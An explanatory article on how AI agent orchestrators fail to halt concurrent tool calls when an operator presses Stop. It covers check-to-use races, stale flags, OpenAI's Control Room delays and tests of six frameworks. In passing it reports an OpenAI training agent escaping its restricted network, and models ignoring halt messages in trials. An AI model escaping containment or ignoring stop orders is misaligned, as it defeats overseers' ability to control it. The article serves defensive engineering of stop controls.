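# Race conditions between a stop command and concurrent tool calls in AI agent orchestrators

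## What does a stop command have to stop in an agent orchestrator?

An agent orchestrator, also called a harness or an agent runtime, is conventional software that turns a language model's text into actions. When the model's reply contains a request to send an email or change a database row, the orchestrator runs the matching function and returns the result so that the model can continue. It often runs several functions at once and can work for a long time with nobody watching each step, so most orchestrators give an operator some way to halt a run.

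Other activities in an agent orchestrator keep running while a stop command takes effect. This can cause a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which concurrent activities take their steps. Programmers call each possible order an interleaving. The orchestrator might drop an email before sending it in one interleaving, but send it a second after the operator's screen shows "stopped" in another.

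### One turn, from reply to result

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from building one desktop harness, defines three useful terms. A turn begins with a message that sets the agent to work and ends when the harness hands control back. Each turn consists of steps, and in each step the harness queries the model once and then runs any tools the model requested. Each of these requests is a tool call, and it has an identifier so that the harness can match exactly one result to it.

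Suppose a company has an agent email three customers, Ada, Ben and Carla, about a price change and record in a database that it has done so. The orchestrator sends the model these instructions, and the model replies with four tool calls, three for the emails and one for the database update. The orchestrator checks whether each call may run, asking a person for approval if the rules require it, and then dispatches, or starts, the call. The call is in flight from dispatch until it finishes. At some point in that period it has its effect, which is the change it makes to the outside world, and it then produces a result. The orchestrator returns all four results to the model in a new request, and the next step begins. The turn normally ends when a reply contains no tool calls. Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Turn*, a specification for the link between an agent and the interface a person uses to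 control it, describes the same cycle and gives each call a visible status of pending, in progress or completed.

The most important moment for a stop command falls while the tool call is still running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop controls in six agent frameworks, places a call's effect at its commit point, after which the tool cannot take the action back by itself. An email reaches this point when the tool hands it off for delivery, and a payment reaches it when the request that captures the money goes out. The tool can abandon its work harmlessly before the commit point, but killing it afterwards does not undo the effect. For example, a mail tool that has handed over its message and is waiting for a receipt still counts as running, but stopping it can no longer prevent the email from being sent.

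Now let the operator press Stop a fifth of a second after the reply arrived. The command sets a halt flag, a stored value that the orchestrator should read before it continues. At that instant the four calls stand as follows:

- Ada's email has passed its commit point, and the tool is waiting for the receipt.
- Ben's email failed with a temporary error, and a timer will retry it in half a second.
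- Carla's email sits in a queue, because every worker thread (a strand of execution inside the program) is busy.
- The database update runs in a child process, a separate program that the orchestrator started. It has opened a transaction and not yet committed it.

Setting the stop flag does not by itself stop the retry timer, the queue or the child process. The timer and the queue have to check the flag, and the child process has to receive a signal or die. Many tools allow only cooperative cancellation, which works if the running code checks for the signal and stops. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* describes this arrangement in the Ruby software kit for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects orchestrators to tools on other servers. The kit never ends tool code by force, so a long-running tool must poll a token to detect the cancellation. According to the Model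 Context Protocol documentation, a worker thread on the calling side also stays blocked on the network after the cancel has won the race, until the connection returns or the user closes it.

A real turn can involve more than these four calls. Joshi reports that in some harnesses, read-only calls start before the model has finished its reply. A command that exceeds its time limit may move to the background, where it keeps running after the turn has ended. Messages that a person types during the work wait in a separate queue. A helper, a second agent that the first one started, runs its own steps and calls. Joshi's harness also retries failed requests to the model, with up to three attempts in each of six rounds and waits between the rounds. If a stop arrives during such a wait, there may be no tool running, only a timer that will trigger another request, and the reply to that request could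 contain new calls.

A stop command has to reach the sources of future tool calls as well as the calls already in flight, because most of the harm can come from work that has not started. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for containing faults that spread from agent to agent, and tests it by planting a faulty output and raising an alarm some time later. Of 76 harmful actions that a timely intervention could still have prevented, the agents had issued only one when the alarm came. Cancelling open calls would have caught only that one, because the other 75 would have come from downstream work that had not yet run. The alarms concerned bad data, not an operator's order to halt everything, but the same reasoning applies to a stop command.

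### Four things "stopped" can mean

In the example, the stop flag is set at 0.2 seconds. If the queue and the retry timer both check it properly, no new call starts once they have done so, and Ben and Carla get no message. The child process doesn't check the flag and commits its database update at 0.9 seconds. Work remains in flight until Ada's receipt arrives at 1.1 seconds. The remaining moment, the acknowledgement that tells the operator the run has stopped, can come at any time after the flag is set, because its timing is a design choice.

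Published protocols differ on what a stop command has to stop. In the Agent Client Protocol, the client should mark every unfinished call as cancelled as soon as it sends the cancel message, but the agent must return the final status "cancelled" only after it has aborted all ongoing operations and sent any pending updates. The operator therefore sees "cancelled" twice, first when the client has sent the request and again when the work has stopped. In between, the client should keep accepting updates, so a call already marked "cancelled" can turn out to have completed.

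An acknowledgement guarantees much less in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a draft extension for long-running calls that a server carries out asynchronously. The server must acknowledge a cancel request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may stay in its working state afterwards or finish normally. The client may delete all its information about the task as soon as it sends the request.

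The Model Context Protocol's rules for ordinary requests allow for a cancel arriving after the server has finished processing, and both sides must handle that case. The server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. If Carla's email did go out, the confirmation is lost, so an operator cannot tell from silence after a cancel whether the request was carried out.

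Joshi found the same separation in a running program. In each of three trials, a person pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in the harness's one-shot mode, which runs a single task and exits. The harness immediately recorded the call as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until it finished, including its side effect. This shows that a harness can acknowledge a stop well before the command ends. The result comes from one mode of one harness, tested by its own builder, and doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

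A test of a stop command has to check more than the on-screen message that the agent has stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent has lost access to its systems and has stopped all activity.

### Two properties of a sound stop

Two requirements cover most of what an operator needs. If all the events of a run are numbered in the order they occur, F is the position at which the stop command sets the flag, and A is the position of the acknowledgement. For any tool call c, d(c) is the position of its dispatch and k(c) is the position of its commit point.

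- **No dispatch after the flag:** d(c) < F for every call that the orchestrator dispatches.
- **No effect after acknowledgement:** k(c) < A for every call that commits.

Joshi's catalogue contains a slightly wider form of the dispatch rule, which also forbids new requests to the model once the harness has accepted a stop. The rule about effects is one of Khan's four clauses for stop controls, and it says that no further effect of the run may occur once the caller observes the stop. Both rules are better applied using the order of events than their clock times. Joshi warns that a stop test can wrongly count an event in the same millisecond as the stop as coming after it, and recommends using sequence numbers instead.

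A single call is enough to show how one of the two properties can hold without the other. Once Carla's email has passed its check of the flag, it can start even if the stop sets the flag afterward. The email has two steps left, dispatch and commit, and the stop has two, flag and acknowledgement. If each pair stays in order, the four steps can interleave in six ways.

| Order of events | No dispatch after the flag | No effect after acknowledgement |
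|---|---|---|
| dispatch, commit, flag, acknowledge | holds | holds |
| dispatch, flag, commit, acknowledge | holds | holds |
| dispatch, flag, acknowledge, commit | holds | broken |
| flag, dispatch, commit, acknowledge | broken | holds |
| flag, dispatch, acknowledge, commit | broken | broken |
| flag, acknowledge, dispatch, commit | broken | broken |

A stop command can guarantee that no tool call starts after the stop flag is set, and that no effect commits after the orchestrator acknowledges the stop. Neither guarantee implies the other. If a call is dispatched before the flag is set but commits after the acknowledgement, the orchestrator has started nothing improper, but it has given the operator a false assurance. Engineers call such a late effect, for example an email, an orphan. If a call is dispatched after the flag is set but commits before the acknowledgement, the orchestrator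 has started a call it should have refused, but the acknowledgement doesn't mislead anyone waiting for it. The orchestrator can prevent late dispatches by itself because dispatch happens inside it. The timing of an effect depends on the tool and often on a distant server, so to prevent late effects the orchestrator has to control the tool, wait for it, or block its effects from reaching the outside world.

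Both properties hold when the order is dispatch, flag, commit, acknowledge, even though Carla then receives an email after the operator pressed Stop. The definitions deliberately allow this because no orchestrator can guarantee that it will recall a message that is already being sent. It can, however, wait to report a halt until it is settled whether the message was sent. The properties also don't cover data consistency. If the stop had prevented the database update, Ada would have her email but the database would have no record of it, so she could be emailed again.

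When all four calls are included, each with the same two steps left, the number of possible interleavings rises from six to 113,400, and a test run exercises only one of them.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide such requirements into safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that nothing bad ever happens, and a finite record can show that it was violated, for example by an email sent after the stop was acknowledged. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, in this case that the stop completes. No finite record can show that this property was violated, because the stop could still complete after the record ends.

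Both stop properties are safety properties, so an orchestrator can satisfy "no effect after acknowledgement" by never acknowledging anything. Khan deliberately limits the contract's clauses to safety and omits liveness. The Model Context Protocol extension for tasks explicitly makes no liveness guarantee, since a cancelled task may never reach the cancelled state. The Agent Client Protocol's rule provides strong safety but leaves liveness at risk, because an agent that must abort everything before it answers can wait forever on one tool that hangs.

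If an orchestrator acknowledges a stop command immediately, the acknowledgement may be false because calls may still be in flight, but waiting for them to finish could delay it for a long time. A deadline helps a little. "Acknowledge within ten seconds" is a safety property, since a clock can show a violation, but the orchestrator still needs an accurate status to report if the child process is busy when time runs out, such as "Stop requested, one database update still running." The Model Context Protocol rules similarly advise applications to show when someone has requested a cancellation, which is a weaker claim than saying that the work has ended.

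### Where a stop can act

The halt flag is only one place to intervene. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, lists six places in an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server on which the agent's program runs, the servers on which the model runs, the computing hardware, and the power supply. Different firms often control these, and a halt at any one of them stops only part of the system.

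Stopping the model's output, or the servers that produce it, prevents the next step but leaves the example's four calls running. Revoking the credential for the mail service acts at the interface, so Ben's retry and Carla's queued message would fail, but the database update would go ahead and the program might look for another route. Shutting down the program's server would remove both the queue and the timer, but someone or something could restart the program elsewhere. Withholding hardware or cutting power is even less selective, and a power cut may destroy the logs that would show which customers had heard the news. None of these six measures can affect Ada's email. Perez uses "program" to cover the orchestrator, its connectors and the services they address. Stop races occur within that single category, between the orchestrator's flag, the tool's process and the credential the tool holds.

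A model that ignores a request to halt is a separate problem from a race condition, in which the orchestrator can dispatch a tool call despite the halt even if the model complies. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent halt messages to agents in the middle of a task. Two older OpenAI models stopped in none of 40 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. A harness that ended the loop itself succeeded in all 120 trials across six models, but those trials used mock tools, so they don't show what happens to a real email that has already been passed to a worker thread.

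## How can a tool call start after the halt flag is set?

An orchestrator normally reads the halt flag before starting a tool call, to check whether someone has stopped the run. But reading the flag and starting the call are separate steps, and the stop command can set the flag between them. The pseudocode below is about the smallest program in which this can happen. One worker handles one call, such as the email to Carla, while a stop handler responds to the operator.

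```
worker(call):
    if halt_flag: refuse the call and return    # C  check
    start(call)                                 # D  dispatch
    ... the tool commits its effect ...         # E  effect

stop_handler():
    halt_flag = true                            # S  set the flag
    tell the operator "stopped"                 # A  acknowledge
```

### Ten orderings of one call

The worker always runs C, D, E in that order, and the handler always runs S before A, but their steps can interleave in any way. There are 10 possible orderings, one for each choice of two positions out of five for S and A. In four of them, S comes before C, so the worker finds the flag set and refuses the call. In the other six, the worker reads the flag before the handler sets it, and the email goes out.

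| Order | Dispatch after the flag? | Effect after acknowledgement? | Still possible if C and D are one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C D E S A | no | no | yes |
| C D S E A | no | no | yes |
| C D S A E | no | yes | yes |
| C S D E A | yes | no | no |
| C S D A E | yes | yes | no |
| C S A D E | yes | yes | no |

In three of the six orders, the worker dispatches the call after the flag is set, and in three the call's effect commits after the acknowledgement. Two orders have both problems, so four of the six break at least one of the two properties. In the worst order, C S A D E, the operator has already read "stopped" when the mail tool starts. The worker has still followed its instructions exactly, and its log would show a passed check followed by a dispatch.

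An orchestrator can prevent late dispatches by making the check and the dispatch a single step, for example with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The worker takes the lock before checking the flag and releases it after starting the call. The stop handler must take the same lock to set the flag.

```
worker(call):
    with lock:
        if halt_flag: refuse the call and return
        start(call)

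stop_handler():
    with lock:
        halt_flag = true
    tell the operator "stopped"
```

The worker now has two steps, CD and E, and the handler has two, which gives six orderings. In three of them, the flag is set first and the worker refuses the call. In the other three (CD E S A, CD S E A and CD S A E), the worker dispatches the call before the flag is set. So no call can be dispatched after the flag is set, but in CD S A E the effect still comes after the acknowledgement, because the tool commits the email after the worker has released the lock. To rule out that order, the orchestrator has to wait for calls in flight to finish before it acknowledges the stop (draining) or have the mail service refuse calls from a stopped run (a fence).

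The worker also has to hold the lock when the call actually starts. If `start(call)` only queues the email, the lock covers only the queueing, and another thread can send the email long after the stop. A lock inside one process also doesn't block a worker in another process. The two processes need a shared lock, or a database transaction that both checks the flag and records the dispatch. If starting a call means waiting for a slow connection, the stop handler waits too, because it can't set the flag until the worker releases the lock.

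Some orchestrators check the flag and dispatch the call as a single step without using a lock. JavaScript programs, for example, usually run on an event loop, where one thread switches between tasks only at marked points. If there is no such point between the check and the dispatch, a stop handler on the same loop can't run between them. If a programmer later adds a pause there, perhaps to write a log entry or ask a person for approval, the stop handler can run during the pause, even though the lines that check and dispatch haven't changed.

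### Why more checks do not close the gap

Checking the flag again just before dispatch catches a stop that arrives between the two checks, but not one that arrives after the second. With two checks, the worker has four steps and the handler has two, so there are 15 possible orderings. The worker refuses the call in nine of them and runs it in six. Those six are the same as before, with the second check in place of C, and four of them still break a property.

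The same holds for any number of checks. With n checks there are (n + 4)(n + 3)/2 orderings, and in all but six the last check comes after the flag is set and stops the call. Ten checks give 91 orderings, of which 85 end in a refusal. Adding checks doesn't remove the other six, because the worker must still take the next step after its last check.

Extra checks make a late dispatch less likely. The probability depends on the length of the check-to-use gap, the time between the last check and the dispatch. The four bad orderings out of 10 don't mean that 40 percent of stops fail, because the orderings are not equally probable. If workers start r calls per second and each call spends g seconds in the gap, an average of r × g calls will be in the gap when a stop arrives at a random moment. At 20 calls per second and a gap of one millisecond, that average is 0.02, or a late dispatch in about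 one stop out of 50. Cutting the gap to 10 microseconds lowers the rate to one in 5,000.

A narrower gap is also harder to find by testing. Someone who presses Stop 100 times would miss the one-millisecond fault about 13 percent of the time and the 10-microsecond fault about 98 percent of the time. A model checker doesn't depend on timing. It can examine every possible order of steps in the same small machine, written in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems.

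Real stops may not arrive at random moments. An operator often presses Stop because something alarming has just appeared on the screen, such as a list of emails the agent is about to send. The orchestrator is checking and starting those calls at the same time, so an estimate that assumes random stops may understate how often a call starts after the flag is set in the cases that matter most.

### Checks that read an old value

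A worker that checks the flag immediately before dispatch can still miss a stop if it reads an old copy of the flag. If the copy was last current a seconds before the read, and dispatch comes g seconds after the read, the worker can miss any stop that arrived in the a + g seconds before dispatch. The pseudocode still applies, but C now marks the moment when the copy was last correct, which may be well before the worker ran the check.

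Ordinary code can leave an orchestrator relying on an old copy of the flag. Suppose the orchestrator reads the flag once at the start of a step and then hands all four calls to the workers. Carla's email may wait in the queue for several seconds after that check. Human approval can make the gap between the check and the call much longer. If the orchestrator checks the flag, asks someone to approve the email and dispatches it as soon as they do, the gap lasts as long as that person takes to answer.

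When many processes share one flag, some may also read an outdated copy of it. Querying a central database before every call adds delay and load, so each process may keep the flag in a cache, a local copy that it refreshes every few seconds. Large databases often have replicas, which are copies that receive changes from a primary server and answer read requests. If the stop handler writes the flag to the primary while the workers read from a replica, the workers can keep starting calls until the change reaches that replica. The delay is usually short, but it can grow when the system is busy or the network fails.

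A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can make a program use an old copy of the flag even when the source code doesn't make one. Joshua Bloch gives a well-known example in the programming guide *Effective Java*. One thread counts upward in a loop until a variable called `stopRequested` becomes true, and another thread sets it to true after one second. The program should end after about a second, but on Bloch's machine it ran forever. Nothing inside the loop changed the variable, so the compiler moved the test outside the loop. The program then read the variable only once, which had much the same effect as keeping the flag in a processor register.

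Java allows this change because the code doesn't indicate that the two threads share the variable. Declaring it `volatile` ensures that the loop sees the other thread's write. A lock also works, but Bloch warns that both the read and the write must use it. For a halt flag, `volatile` fixes only the stale read, because another thread can still set the flag between the check and the dispatch. The lock shown earlier fixes both problems, provided every worker and every stop handler uses it.

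These copies can stay out of date for different lengths of time. A cache with a fixed lifetime has a firm limit, so an operator who waits that long knows no worker is still using the old value. A replica's delay usually has no firm limit, and Bloch's loop would never have ended. A cache also loses its limit if a worker that cannot reach the central flag keeps using the last value it read.

### OpenAI's Control Room

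OpenAI has built a stop system and accepts that its cached checks can delay a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on November 9, 2026, describes a central service that tracks jobs using models on the company's research infrastructure, including training runs and evaluations, and can stop them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that a researcher's program first registers with Control Room and receives a job ID. The program attaches this ID to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. Before answering, the engine checks that the job may continue. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped, and the engine then refuses the job's requests.

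In the pseudocode, C is the engine's check and D is the start of the model's reply. If the engine checked with Control Room on every request, only a short gap would remain. Because of the volume of traffic, OpenAI caches authorisations, so a job can continue for a while on permission that Control Room gave before the stop. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that this cache causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, and that OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

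OpenAI describes the start of the 35 seconds in two ways. The opening of its post measures from "a decision to intervene". The more precise definition, which The Indian Express quotes, measures from when Control Room receives the instruction until "further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and covers safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), also measures from the stop instruction. The 35 seconds therefore exclude the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and send the order.

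That extra time can be much longer than 35 seconds. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way out of its restricted network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A 35-second limit on carrying out the stop order would have shortened that delay very little.

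A large job can also make many requests in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each agent in a job that size sent one request every ten seconds, and the engines accepted old authorisations for the full 35 seconds, the agents could make 35,000 more requests after the stop order. Each reply could contain new tool calls.

Control Room cuts off the model's output, but as ETV Bharat explains, the workload's code keeps running. Tool calls that the model has already requested, like the four in the price-change example, can therefore still start. Other safeguards have to limit what these calls can reach. For example, OpenAI trains its frontier models in sandboxes without internet access.

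The inference engine is still a sensible place for this check. According to Diario TI, OpenAI reasons that researchers write workload code in many places and change it often, whereas only a few code paths lead to the models. A stop at the engine works even if the workload is faulty or has no stop function. OpenAI also regularly looks for engines started without the check. The system covers research, and customer-facing servers have separate shutdown procedures.

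If the Control Room service fails or someone disables it, the engines can't reach the central flag and refuse all requests until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. An outage therefore can't leave a stopped job running indefinitely on an old authorisation, but it does halt every healthy job covered by the rule. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had applied the rule to all research jobs with frontier models and planned to cover the remaining research jobs within days.

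### The same gap in operating systems

Security engineers have studied the check-to-use gap for decades as time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. W. S. McPhee described the problem in a 1974 paper on the integrity of OS/VS2, an IBM mainframe operating system. After the system checked a value that a user's program had supplied, the program could change the value before the system used it.

Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger studied the same fault in Unix file handling in 1996. In the classic case, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, so the program writes to the password file instead. Bishop and Dilger looked for such pairs of steps by analysing programs' source code.

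Repeated checks have a poor record against attackers who exploit the gap between checking a file and opening it. In 2004, Drew Dean and Alan Hu proposed that a program check and open the file several times, so that an attacker would have to win a series of races. A year later, Nikita Borisov and colleagues showed an attack that beat this defence with very high probability, partly by slowing the program's file lookups. An operator who presses Stop isn't trying to exploit the gap, so extra checks of a halt flag are more useful than they were against a determined attacker, but the flag can still be set between the last check and the start of the tool call.

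An operating system can also prevent a race by copying a user's value into protected memory, then checking and using only that copy. This blocks an attacker who changes the original after the check. The same method would make a stop command less reliable, because a worker using a private copy of the halt flag would miss the operator's later order to stop. Checking the flag and starting the tool call in a single step would work, since the flag could then change only before both or after both.

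Research on these races in AI agents is still sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) classifies 39 papers on the security of the software around AI agents and places only two in the TOCTOU category. The survey also describes a flaw, since fixed, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted a dialog asking whether to trust the project. Rashidi regards this as the same kind of race, but it is a more basic failure than the one in the pseudocode because the action didn't wait for the check.

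### When the checked fact lies outside the orchestrator

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents the first study of TOCTOU faults in agents built on language models. In the faults it studies, an agent checks the state of the outside world in one tool call and relies on the result in another. For example, an agent might read a calendar and find a free hour, but a colleague takes that hour before the agent books a meeting. Even a perfect halt flag would not prevent this, because no one has ordered the agent to stop.

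Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They removed tasks designed for a different kind of attack and tasks that needed only one tool call, leaving 66. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each and judged that 56 contained a possible TOCTOU fault, where a later call relied on something an earlier one had read. They then tried three defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's main model.

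Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 percent in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these weak results to missing context, since the monitor had only the tools' descriptions. Fusing two risky tools into one had a much larger effect on timing. It cut the average gap between the two calls in the messaging environment from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to process the first result before issuing the second call.

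With all three defences in use, the share of executed runs containing a fault fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight faulty runs to about five, which is too small to be strong evidence. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain how a starting rate of 12 percent is consistent with 55 of the 66 tasks having vulnerable plans. The timing result is more convincing because it follows directly from removing a slow step.

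The two calls in the fused tools are still 0.07 seconds apart, so the colleague's booking can arrive between them, although Lilienthal and Hong call these tools atomic. The orchestrator can't close this gap with its own lock because it doesn't control the calendar. The calendar service would have to check and book in one step, for example by accepting a booking only if the hour is still free. The orchestrator does control both the halt flag and the dispatch, so it can check the flag and dispatch a call in one step.

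Fusing tools can also make a stop less precise. When reading the calendar and booking the meeting are separate calls, the orchestrator can check the halt flag between them and refuse the booking. When they are fused into one tool, a stop that arrives after the reading has begun goes unchecked before the booking, unless the programmer puts a check inside the tool.

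## What happens to parallel and running tool calls when a run is paused or cancelled?

An operator can pause a run or cancel it. An approval pause holds the run while a person decides whether to allow an action, and the run then continues from the same point. A cancellation ends the run. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent framework from Amazon Web Services, makes the same distinction. Other tool calls may be running when either command arrives, and the command often fails to reach them.

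The most detailed measurements come from Khan's July 2026 study, which tested both pausing and cancelling in six open-source frameworks. A framework is a library that developers use to build an orchestrator, so a flaw in its stop commands can affect every orchestrator built on it.

### Four promises that a stop implies

Khan wrote four clauses, B1 to B4, describing what an operator expects of a stop, and decided before each test what would count as a violation. An effect is gated if a person has to approve it first.

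| Clause | Promise | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| B1, approval | No gated effect executes between the pause and the decision | An effect beside the approval gate executes while the run waits |
| B2, rejection | A rejected effect never executes | The effect beside the gate has already happened when the person rejects |
| B3, resume | Each logical effect executes at most once | An effect from before the gate executes again after approval |
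| B4, cancellation | No further effect lands after the caller observes the stop | The caller observes the cancellation, and then the effect lands |
| B4, timeout | The same | The caller receives a timeout report, and then the effect lands |

B4 applies the rule "no effect after acknowledgement" to cancellations and timeouts. None of the clauses covers dispatch, so a call that starts late but has no effect doesn't violate them.

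No vendor has published these clauses as a specification. Khan infers them partly from vendors' wording, such as LangGraph's phrase "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". He also cites an open issue in which a maintainer treats the lack of a barrier across several pending approvals as a defect. He therefore calls a failure a contract mismatch and lets the maintainers decide whether it is a bug.

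### Six frameworks, tested without a model

Each of Khan's tests, or probes, is a very small workflow built in the framework being tested. Plain functions stand in for tools, and log entries stand in for effects such as emails or payments, so the log shows when each effect happened and how many times. The probes use no model, because the framework alone decides how to run a set of calls once a model has requested them. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, where parallel calls come from a single model reply, Khan scripted the reply. Each probe has a yes-or-no result, and the results were the same in at least three separate environments.

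In the results below, a threaded tool runs on a worker thread, and an async tool runs on the program's event loop.

| Framework | What runs in parallel | Effect beside an approval gate | Threaded tool after cancellation | Async tool after cancellation | Tool after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Nodes of a graph | Executes | Effect lands | Stops | Effect lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Handlers of events | Executes | Effect lands | No result | Stops |
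| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Recipients of messages | Executes | Effect lands | Stops | Effect lands |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Tool calls in one reply | Executes | Effect lands | Stops | Async tool stops; SDK refuses a timeout on a synchronous tool |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Tasks of a crew of agents | Has no such gate | Effect lands | No result | Effect lands, then the timeout appears |
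| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Nodes of a graph | Executes | Does not apply | Effect lands | Effect lands |

Every framework with an approval gate failed B1 and B2. The B2 failures follow from the B1 failures, since nobody can prevent an effect that has already happened, so they aren't separate evidence. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, and Khan leaves the framework out of the approval results. Both versions of LangGraph also failed B3 by repeating an effect when the run resumed.

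### How an effect gets past an approval gate

Two calls in the same step are siblings, and a sibling leak occurs when one of them has its effect while the other waits for approval. Suppose the company requires approval for the email to Carla, its largest customer, but not for the email to Ada. In LangGraph, which runs a workflow as a graph of connected nodes, this happens:

1. The orchestrator puts the two emails on parallel branches of one superstep, a group of nodes that LangGraph runs together before it starts the next group.
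2. Carla's branch reaches the approval request and suspends itself.
3. Ada's branch carries on, and the mail tool sends her email.
4. The superstep ends. LangGraph saves the state of the run, starts no further superstep and passes the approval request to the program that called it.
5. A person reads Carla's draft, sees that the price is wrong and rejects it. Ada already has the wrong price.

A faster rejection of the draft would not have saved Ada from the mistake, because in every failing probe the sibling call finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. Khan also varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five lengths, and the sibling call took effect in all 100 runs. In a separate demonstration, the sibling call sent a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before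 a scripted rejection.

In the sibling leak, the framework's schedule produces the same bad order every time, so the outcome doesn't depend on timing as it does in the check-to-use gap, where a shorter gap lowers the risk.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph to find out which effects escape. Each workflow was a tree of three to eight nodes, with one approval gate and one to three nodes that had effects. The remaining nodes only read data.

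| Position of the effect | Executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same superstep | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph's pause holds back every superstep that has not begun, so the only calls that run despite the pause are those in the superstep already in progress when a branch reaches the gate. If Ada's branch had first needed to look up her address, her email would have been in the next superstep and waited for the decision. Adding or removing a harmless lookup can therefore change whether an email waits, even under the same approval rule. The sweep covers only LangGraph, and the evidence for the other schedulers comes from much smaller workflows.

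A developer could reply that Ada's email needed no approval, so the framework was right to send it. Khan agrees that parallel branches should not generally block one another, but argues that someone who requires approval before a refund expects that refund to wait. In the probes, though, the action that ran during the pause was in a branch parallel to the approval step, and the sweep shows that actions placed after an approval step did wait. This behavior is most harmful when an operator assumes "paused" means the whole run has stopped, or when a programmer puts an approval request in one node and the action it should cover in a parallel one.

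Some designs state that a pause covers only a single call, so operators have no reason to think that everything has stopped. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for business software, a call that needs approval returns an identifier for the pending request, and the agent may work on other tasks while it waits.

### Why a cancelled tool can keep running

Cancellation produces a different failure, the orphan, which is a tool call that takes effect after its run is cancelled. Khan cancelled runs while a tool was running on a worker thread. In all five Python frameworks, the caller observed the cancellation, and the tool still took effect afterwards.

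Python has two ways of running a tool, and they respond differently to a stop. An async function pauses at points marked `await`, and Python cancels it by raising an exception where it is waiting. Unless the function catches the exception, it ends there, so a later line that sends an email never runs. Async tools therefore stopped cleanly in all three Python frameworks for which Khan gives a result: LangGraph, the Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

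Many tools are not async. A mail library, for example, may block until the server answers, which would freeze every other task on the event loop. The framework therefore runs the tool in a worker thread and waits for the result. Cancelling the run ends the wait, but the thread keeps running because Python has no safe way to kill an arbitrary thread, so the email can still go out a second later. Whether the stop command works then depends on the mail library, and an operator usually can't tell from the screen whether the running tool is async.

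In Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, even async work kept running after the stop. Outside code can't interrupt an async JavaScript function. The standard cancellation mechanism, `AbortSignal`, is cooperative, so it works only if the function checks the signal or passes it to an operation that does, such as a web request. When Khan ran the same logic in LangGraph.js, the framework acknowledged the abort, but the effect still occurred.

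Khan considers orphans less serious than sibling leaks because each orphan involves only one effect in flight, though a run with several threaded tools can leave several orphans. Users have also reported the problem outside his tests. Khan found a public report of a LangGraph subgraph, a workflow nested inside another, that did not stop on cancellation. Another user reported a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

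### A command that outlived Stop

When a tool starts other programs, a stop has to reach those programs too. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes a failure in the company's own agent software. An operator approved the command `sleep 120`, which only waits for two minutes, and then pressed Stop. The browser promptly showed the tool as interrupted, but the shell that had started the command and the `sleep` process were both still running on the host machine.

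ConnectOnion runs blocking Python code on a thread that it can abandon. When someone presses Stop, the software withdraws the thread's permission to report results and ignores any late output, so it can't affect the conversation. Any external work continues unless the tool ends it. The shell command tool couldn't do this because it made a blocking call and had no access to the agent, so it couldn't check whether its permission had been withdrawn.

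Killing only the shell would not have solved the problem, because its child processes can outlive it. The repaired tool starts each command in a new session, which puts the shell and its children in one process group, and checks its permission while it collects output. On a stop or a timeout, it signals the whole group to terminate, then kills any process still running after a short grace period. A child that moves itself into another group could still keep running. The repair covers only commands run through ConnectOnion's host service, and direct local calls keep the old behaviour.

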